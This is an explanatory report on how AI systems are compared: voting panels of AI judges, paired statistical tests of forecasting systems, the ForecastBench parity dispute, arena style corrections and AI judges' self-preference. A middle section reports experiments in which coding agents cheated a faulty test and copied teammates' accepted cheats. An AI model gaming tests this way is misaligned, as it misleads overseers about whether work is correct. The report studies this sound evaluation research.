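Developers also have AI judges vote, partly so that no single judge's quirks, such as self-preference, decide the result. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on four sets of 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the event that better explains how a story reached its ending, and in RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers to a prompt.

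| Items | Effective number of judges | Panel's vote | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best judge, although on MNLI it was 4.5 points better than the average judge. Kohli identified the best judge using the same items on which the panel was tested, which a user could not do in advance. The best judge also differed by dataset, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on SNLI and RewardBench.

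More elaborate voting rules helped little. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on other items changed the panel's score by at most 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step on MNLI made their errors more alike, which reduced the effective number of judges to 1.94. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items, and Kohli counted 9.1% of these verdicts as wrong.

### What counts as a judge's error

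In MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had labelled the item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected these labels for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. For MNLI and SNLI, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority answer among the 100 people differed from the original majority answer on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

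Some of these items have no clear answer. In one, the question is whether a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise implies that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people said that it does, and fifty said that the statement might or might not be true. With a tie like this, whether a judge is counted as wrong depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Exact ties are rare, and Kohli found that breaking them the other way hardly changed the results, but narrow majorities create nearly the same problem.

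All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed on most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. In many of the shared errors, the judges therefore sided with a large minority of people.

But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the judges' shared errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still 2.67, and it was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers. Kohli also estimated that ten randomly chosen people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the ambiguous sets, so people's departures from the majority were less alike than the judges'. The judges share real errors, but the 9.1% is not the rate of clear mistakes in unanimous verdicts.

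### More independent but not always more accurate

Kohli's judges included older models such as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models. On RewardBench, the errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The errors of these frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models.

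Adding the five small models to the six frontier judges therefore raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The last column below is for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safe answers.

| Panel | Effective number, RewardBench | Vote, RewardBench | Vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
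| All six frontier judges | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

In Hossain and colleagues' results, mixing strong and weak judges gave the most accurate vote only on PKU-SafeRLHF, although their introduction makes the claim without that limit. On RewardBench, the panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate.

Even the improvement from 90.0% to 91.5% may come from how the researchers scored ties. They counted tied votes as wrong, which could lower the score of a panel of six judges but not a panel of eleven, which cannot tie. Ties occurred on up to 5% of the items, so breaking them at random might have removed the difference.

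The effective number rose without a matching gain in accuracy because it measures only how independent the judges' errors are. Five judges that voted by coin flip would make errors unrelated to any other judge's. Adding them to the six frontier judges would raise the effective number to about 5, more than adding the small models did, even though their votes would contain no information.

The effective number is more useful for deciding how certain a result is. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues used the five small models with two prompts each as ten judges. They drew repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, and in each sample the judges cast 1,000 votes on which answer in each pair was better. A statistical test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%.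 One answer in each pair was known to be better, so the difference was real, but the first test would also produce too many false alarms where no difference existed.

### Errors that spread between systems

The judges in these panels did not see one another's votes. If they had, they might have agreed more often without becoming more accurate. A majority vote of three independent voters who are each 80% accurate is correct 89.6% of the time, but if two of them copy the first, the vote is unanimous and correct only 80% of the time. In the debates over Fermi questions, the copies' answers also converged while their item-level error stayed the same.

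Exchange can also spread an error that systems rarely make alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

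Vaid then planted the same cheat in the record and varied its label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat gave them working code for passing the test.

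Contact between agents caused only some of the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was a common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, because it led many agents to make the same error without communicating.

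Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and tasks that agents could not pass honestly. Other OpenAI models and two open-weight models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team of different models may therefore include some that resist an error the others tend to make.

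Exchange between members can also be useful, because they can learn from one another's evidence. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five models revise their answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 34% to 62%. But most of the gain probably didn't come from pooling knowledge, because it was nearly the same with one teammate (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The prompt had made models answer before explaining their reasoning, and revising let them reason first.

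### Recognizable answers and estimates

How a group should combine its answers depends on whether it can recognize a correct one. Fortuna and Bertalanič borrow a distinction from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a disjunctive task, such as solving an equation, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the group recognizes it as correct. In a compensatory task, such as a Fermi question, the group combines its members' estimates so that their errors can cancel.

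A perfect checker makes a disjunctive task much easier. If three independent solvers are each 80% accurate, at least one of them is correct 99.2% of the time, while a majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time. Without a checker, much of this advantage goes unused. On the school mathematics problems, models answered correctly 34.3% of the time and at least one of thirty answers was correct on 54.4% of the problems, but voting recovered almost none of the difference.

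Recognizing a good estimate is harder. On the Fermi questions, a single estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 31.6% of the time, and at least one of thirty estimates was that close on 57.3% of the questions. But nothing in an estimate of 20 million shows whether it is better than one of 200 million. Averaging all thirty estimates raised accuracy only to 33.4%.

Estimates that are each wrong can also average out to the right answer, whereas wrong votes can't combine into a correct one. If the true value is 100 million, estimates of 10 million and 1 billion are both wrong by a factor of ten, but their average on a logarithmic scale is exactly right. This may explain why five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters beat the best of them when they pooled their Fermi estimates but lost to it when they voted. Their vote scored 39.8% on the tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge,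 2.5 points below the best model.

A checker can also make systematic errors. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments rejected every correct solution and accepted cheats. With such a test, collecting more attempts makes the group more likely to accept a wrong answer. If an agent working alone cheats successfully 7% of the time, and the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of thirty will cheat its way past the test. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed further tests that the agents cannot see.

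## Comparing AI systems on questions with known answers

Suppose two forecasting systems have Brier scores of 0.100 and 0.115 on past questions. The first may be better, or it may have been lucky, because scores vary widely from question to question. A team can reduce the role of luck by giving both systems the same questions and comparing their scores question by question. Statisticians call this a paired comparison.

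### Pairing the scores

If each system's score on a single question has a standard deviation of σ, and the two systems' scores have a correlation of ρ, then over n questions

standard error of the difference = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose σ = 0.2 and n = 500. If the systems answered two unrelated sets of 500 questions, ρ is zero and the standard error is 0.0126. The gap of 0.015 is then 1.2 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. If both answered the same 500 questions and ρ is 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.0057 and the gap is 2.6 standard errors. Without pairing, each system would need to answer 2,500 questions to reach the same precision.

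The systems' scores are correlated because the systems share errors on hard questions and surprising outcomes. Averaging the systems' answers doesn't remove these shared errors, but they cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's. Two systems with nearly identical errors are therefore easy to compare, though combining them helps little.

In Murphy's tests of forecasting systems, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores. If the remaining variance was uncorrelated between systems, the correlation ρ between two systems' scores was about 0.62, and pairing cut the standard error by 38%. Pairing also reduced the lead of Murphy's own system, BLF, over xAI's Grok 4.20. BLF's overall Brier Index of 73.3 was 2.8 points higher than Grok's, but Grok had answered only the first of two sets of questions, and BLF had done worse on that set than on the second. On the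 first set, BLF led by 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.51, meaning that equally good systems would differ by at least this much about half the time.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula treats all outcomes as independent. Murphy's 200 questions about data series had several forecast dates, such as a week, a month and three months ahead, so they produced 591 outcomes. If the differences between two systems have a correlation of 0.5 within a question, three outcomes from one question count as only 1.5 independent ones, and the true standard error is 41% larger than the formula gives.

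Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap that draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and recomputes the difference thousands of times to see how much it varies. Murphy drew whole questions when testing the parts of BLF, but individual outcomes when comparing BLF with its rivals. The published tests therefore probably understate the uncertainty in the comparison with rivals.

Noise also adds to the uncertainty. In the example with 500 shared questions, the difference has a variance of 0.016 per question. If half of that is noise, running both systems five times and averaging each one's scores reduces the variance to 0.0096 and the standard error from 0.0057 to 0.0044. The team has to average the scores, because averaging the forecasts would measure the accuracy of a pool of five runs. Extra runs and extra questions don't reduce chance effects that apply to all of a system's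 answers, such as the effect of the random seed used in training.

### Wrong keys and leaked answers

Pairing does nothing about faults in the test itself, and the smaller standard error can make a biased result look more convincing.

Random mistakes in the answer key mostly shrink the gap between systems. Two models that are right on 95% and 85% of four-option questions would score about 90% and 81% if 5% of the answers in the key were wrong at random. The comparison is distorted more if the weaker model makes the same mistakes as the key and the stronger one does not. Each such question marks the weaker model's wrong answer as right and the stronger model's right answer as wrong, so if 5% of all questions are like this, the gap shifts by 10 points in the weaker model's favor.

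An answer key can also reward a strategy, such as predicting the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2025) describes a design in which market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, counted toward the leaderboard before anyone knew the outcome. Until then, the benchmark scored forecasts against the current crowd forecast. A system that predicted the crowd's later forecast exactly would have had a perfect provisional score whatever the outcome.

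Contamination favours whichever system has seen more of the answers. The research group Epoch AI points out that questions about the future avoid this problem. Tests on past events need safeguards. Murphy used models whose training data ended before the forecast dates, filtered the search results by date, and had a language model remove results that revealed later news. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

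That share is small, but a system may read many results for each question. If it reads 30 and the leaks are spread evenly, 36% of questions have at least one leak, although later information does not always reveal the outcome. Any leaked outcome could help only BLF, because its rivals had submitted their forecasts before the events, while Murphy ran BLF afterwards.

### The choice of questions

Even with a perfect key and no leaks, the ranking can depend on which questions are in the test. Suppose system A is better on finance and system B is better on politics:

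| Brier score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Finance questions | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Politics questions | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Test with 70% finance, 30% politics | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Test with 30% finance, 70% politics | 0.158 | 0.128 |

A scores higher on the first test, and B scores higher on the second. Their ranking reverses when finance makes up 60% of the questions. Adding more questions in the same proportions would only make each result more certain. Someone choosing between A and B should weight the two subjects by how often they expect to ask about each.

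ForecastBench mixes two kinds of questions. Half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series, such as whether a stock price will rise by a certain date. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was the best language model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 the best on market questions. The benchmark gives the two categories equal weight in its overall score. By August 2026 the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions but only 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much in their score as a dataset question.

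A benchmark can also leave out the kind of question a user cares about. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. ForecastBench's simple yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this weakness.

Developers should therefore publish an error profile beside the single score. It could give the system's score for each subject, its overall bias, how much it hedges and how much its answers vary between runs. For people who pool systems, it could also show how strongly the system's errors correlate with those of other well-known systems. Suppose system C has a Brier score of 0.120 and an overall bias of 5 points, while system D has a score of 0.125 and a bias of 10 points. Subtracting the bias from the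 forecasts lowers a Brier score by roughly the square of the bias, so the corrected scores are 0.1175 for C and 0.115 for D. The single scores favour C, but a user who can correct the forecasts should choose D.

### Systems that answered different questions

Pairing is impossible when two forecasters have no questions in common. This often happens on ForecastBench, which issues new questions every two weeks. Plain Brier scores would favour the forecaster who received easier questions, so the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty.

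For market questions, it uses the market price on the day the forecasts are due:

1. Calculate the squared error of the price on each question. This is the question's difficulty.
2. Subtract it from the forecaster's squared error on the same question, and average the results.
3. Add the average difficulty of all market questions, which is the same number for everyone.
4. Convert the sum to the Brier Index.

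*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the superforecasters' score. Their Brier score on their 57 market questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the Brier Index. *Beyond Brier* points out that when everyone has answered the same questions, the adjustment changes the level of the scores but not their order.

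Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own scores with a two-way fixed effects model:

score = forecaster's level + question's difficulty + remainder

Suppose X and Y answered one set of questions, and Y and Z answered another. X scored 0.02 better than Y on the first set, and Z scored 0.03 better than Y on the second. The model therefore estimates that Z is 0.01 better than X. Both comparisons add error to this estimate, so if each difference has a standard error of 0.006, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.0085.

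The inference fails if Y changes between the two sets. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, and if this made Y 0.01 worse on the second set, that would account for Z's whole lead over X. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once its training data is more than a year old.

Both adjustments assume that a hard question worsens everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus checked this on 423,396 market forecasts. When the market's squared error was 1 unit higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.67 higher. The adjustment therefore subtracts too much on hard questions, which makes a forecaster who got many of them look better than they are. But Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' different mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006, to their disadvantage.

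The market adjustment also works only if the market is always equally hard to beat. If prices reflected more information in 2026 than in 2024, beating the market by as much as the superforecasters did would take more skill now than it did then.

The published index can also mislead because it changes with the average difficulty of the questions, which step 3 adds to every score. Newly resolved questions raised that average between April and August 2026, and the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Their forecasts dated from July 2024, and their margin over the market had not changed. Ratios between scores shift for the same reason. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty and the same absolute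 difference, it would have been only 33% larger.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench (lower is better), and GPT-4.5, the best language model on the leaderboard, had 0.101. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-values for a difference in overall accuracy were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

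A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that there is none. On the market questions, for example, Cassi led the superforecasters by 0.0047. Dominus gives 95% confidence intervals for each side's margin over the market. Because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, their uncertainties add up, and the interval for the lead runs from roughly −0.020 to +0.029. Either side could be ahead by as much as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

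Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its points are sound. The human forecasts came from one exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. About eight people forecast each question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 people who share their reasoning. The institute acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time.

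The benchmark's current setup may also favour AI systems. Their developers know the form of the dataset questions and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters had not seen them before. Developers can also enter many systems, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that, with enough attempts, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that covers only dataset questions, but by mid-April three had dropped below them. In July, the same board had 17 entries above the superforecasters, which is harder to explain by chance.

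Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants in its main competition the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying makes it hard to tell how well a system would forecast without the market price. But the superforecasters could have copied it too, since they also saw it and some referred to it in their explanations.

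Dominus tested whether any entry had improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was reliably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as the price forecasters were given, but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and had a Brier score 0.0076 better. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price their forecasters were given. Still, about three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying that older price would have. ForecastBench's own runs of standard models scored about 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecast worse.

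Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correcting for the other tests. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi. The institute had singled it out in July because it led on market questions, and that lead was probably based on largely the same results.

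The finding about the market is consistent with the finding of parity, since two forecasters can be equally accurate without either improving on the market price. However, it means that a high score on market questions is weak evidence of independent judgment.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered few events. In Good Judgment's main example, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the cut happens.

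### Giving both sides the same treatment

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared a single language model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Pooling forecasts can give the crowd a large advantage. Suppose each person's avoidable errors have a variance of 0.02, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.4. Averaging eight people's forecasts reduces the variance to 0.0095, which improves the Brier score by about 0.01. In this example, pooling alone would account for half of GPT-4.5's deficit in October 2025.

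The leading AI entries now pool forecasts too. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI averaged eight forecasts from one model, and Cassi combined forecasts from o3 and GPT-5. Cassi's system also compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered if they differed greatly, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Comparing such a system with a crowd's median is fair, but the result provides little evidence about whether a single run of a model can match a single superforecaster.

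Recalibrating only one side can also decide the result. Before any correction, system C in the earlier example leads D by 0.005. Correcting only C increases its lead to 0.0075, but correcting both puts D ahead by 0.0025. Researchers who want to know which system's forecasts contain more information should apply the same procedure to both and fit it on questions outside the comparison. Alur and colleagues did part of this when they extremized the superforecasters' forecasts as well as those of the AIA Forecaster.

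A buyer who will use both systems as sold should compare them as sold, even if only one developer includes a correction, provided that developer finalized the correction before the test. Cassi told the institute that it did not recalibrate its forecasts, so one-sided recalibration probably doesn't explain Cassi's result.

### The standings in late 2026

Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, reports that in September 2026 superforecasters had an overall score of 68.9 on ForecastBench, the best AI system 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. The institute behind ForecastBench planned a new round with superforecasters that autumn to replace the forecasts from 2024.

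Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares Metaculus's ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, combining each group's forecasts into one. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026 (p = 0.935 for the summer lead).

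That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the comparison could miss the difference between giving the actual outcome a 70% probability and giving it 74%. Even so, it is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench comparison, because it needs no adjustment for difficulty and uses current human forecasts. It also partly answers Good Judgment's objection, since the professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts.

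The result depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best AI systems and the best people are now so close that their ranking can depend on the contest and on whether they compete alone or in teams.

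## Comparing AI systems by preference votes and AI judgments

For tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a cover letter, developers compare systems by people's preferences or AI judges' verdicts. Both people and AI judges make systematic errors, which can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

### From votes to a ranking

On a public arena such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A model's share of wins is a poor measure of its quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength β and assumes that

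log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B).

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C. The log-odds are 0.405 and 0.847, so if C's strength is set to 0, B's is 0.847 and A's is the sum, about 1.25. The formula predicts that A would win 78% of votes against C, even though no votes have compared the two directly. Arenas usually report strengths on a scale where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, which puts A 70 points above B and B 147 points above C.

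If A and C later meet and A wins only 65 of 100 votes, no set of strengths fits all three results. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the arena finds the strengths by logistic regression, which chooses the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Here the fitted strengths predict 55% for A against B (the actual result was 60%), 65% for B against C (actual 70%) and 70% for A against C (actual 65%).

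A single ranking also hides differences in voters' tastes. Suppose 65% of voters prefer each of three chatty models to a terse one, and the other 35% prefer the terse model to all three. The terse model ranks last, although more than a third of voters would rank it first.

In 2025, critics of Chatbot Arena objected that a company could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, which might be the highest partly by luck. If ten equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 8 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average. The critics also pointed out that developers of closed models received far more of the arena's data than developers of open ones, and could use it to tune their models to the preferences of the arena's voters.

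### Length and style

Voters respond to presentation as well as content, so a model can gain points by writing longer answers with more headings and bold type. LMSYS (2024), the organization then behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for this in August 2024. It adds style to the regression as if style were another contestant. For length alone, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)/(sum of both lengths).

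Because the length difference is divided by the sum of the lengths, a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) matters for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but hardly at all for answers of 500 and 520. Suppose two models are equally good apart from length, one writes answers twice as long, and γ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so the model with longer answers wins 55% of votes and leads by 35 points. Including the length term in the regression gives the two models the same strength.

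Answer lengths vary from question to question, so the regression can estimate γ from whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual. If one model's answers were always exactly twice as long as the other's, we could not use votes between those two to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

When Li and colleagues controlled for length, headings, bold type and lists, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues warn that the correction may remove too much, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as explaining how they reached a conclusion, and voters may have been rewarding the explanation.

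Other arenas have adopted the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length and formatting, as well as loading time, since people may prefer the answer that appears first. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added a control for emotional tone to Chatbot Arena because recent models seemed more expressive. These controls correct only for features that someone has thought to measure.

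AI judges favor long answers even more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The AI judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between AI judges and people was close to zero for answers of similar length, but 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

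In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), one judge's scores fell with answer length (a correlation of −0.18), another's rose (+0.23), and the average of four judges had almost no correlation with length (+0.01). But ten of the twelve judges in PRIMEAPE favoured the longer answer more often than people did, so averaging them would leave much of the error in place.

The order of the answers also affects the verdict. When the PRIMEAPE judges compared the same two answers in both orders, they chose whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Averaging the verdicts from both orders gives neither model an advantage from its position.

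### Favouritism, leniency and quality

An AI judge that prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Self-preference is the excess over a reference verdict:

self-preference = how often the judge prefers its own answer − how often the reference prefers that answer.

If an AI judge prefers its own answers in 70% of comparisons and human graders prefer them in 60%, the judge's self-preference is 10 percentage points. Checkable correct answers or the verdicts of other AI judges can also serve as the baseline instead of human preferences.

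When the other judges serve as the reference, researchers have every model grade every model. Suppose three models mark one another's work out of 100:

| Judge | A's work | B's work | C's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 79 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 65 | 63 |

Every judge gives A the highest mark, so A is probably the best model. Judge B gives C's work 5 points more than judge A does, so B is more lenient than A. Judge C gives B's work 5 points less than judge A does, so C is stricter than A.

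C's favouritism is easy to miss because C ranks its own work last and gives it 63, almost the same as the other judges' average of 62.5. But C is 5 points stricter than A, which gave this work 60, so C should have given it 55. C therefore favours its own work by 8 points. The same calculation gives 4 points for B and none for A.

The grid can't detect an error that all the judges share. For example, if all three overrate long answers, the wordiest model looks better than it is.

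Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, made such a grid for eleven open-weight models that answer questions about images. After they accounted for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average. The smallest model favoured itself by 12.9 points, so the other ten averaged about 1.6.

### Self-preference in recent models

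Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model score and rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Five of the eight judges show how much the result depends on the measure:

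| Judge | Places higher than other judges put it | Score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher than they did. Like judge C in the example, it is strict but favours its own answers. Opus ranked its own answers above those of nearly all its rivals, but the other judges also ranked them near the top.

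The other judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could have ranked them only about one place higher, even by always putting them first. It ranked them 0.97 places higher, which is nearly the maximum, so this figure does not show that Opus favours itself less than Sol does. The 1.22 also includes a small effect of the other judges' favouritism, because judges that move their own answers up push everyone else's down. If moving an answer up by d places lowers each of the other seven by d/7 on average, each judge raised its own answer by about 1.07 places, and the other judges' favouritism accounts for the remaining 0.15.

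The bias did not depend on the judges knowing who wrote the answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the list of marking criteria left it about the same, at 1.26. The judges were probably responding to style or to kinds of argument that they use themselves. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Physicians have not finished checking the rankings, so the bias is still measured only against the opinions of other AI judges.

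In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues compared each AI judge with human labels and with unrelated AI judges. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family showed self-preference, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but was 7.0 points too harsh on those of an older GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 70B was 3.2 points too harsh on its own answers. Self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety. One annotator labelled each comparison and another person reviewed it, so individual tastes may have affected the human labels.

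Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better work by people on research tasks drawn from Epoch's work.

### The argument that tests overstate the effect

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) points out that common tests for self-preference count how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. These are often questions that the judge could not answer correctly, so it may choose its own answer because it cannot recognize a good answer from anyone, rather than because it favours itself.

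They therefore added a control, replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measuring how much more strongly the judge preferred its own. When they applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

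The control can also reverse a comparison between judges. On a set of general instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave its own inferior answer an average of 49.8% of its preference, while the model with 32 billion gave its own only 22.3%. The small model therefore looks more biased before the control is applied. However, it was close to guessing and preferred other models' inferior answers just as much, so its excess preference for its own was −0.2 points. The large model's excess was +11.9 points, which indicates that it favoured itself.

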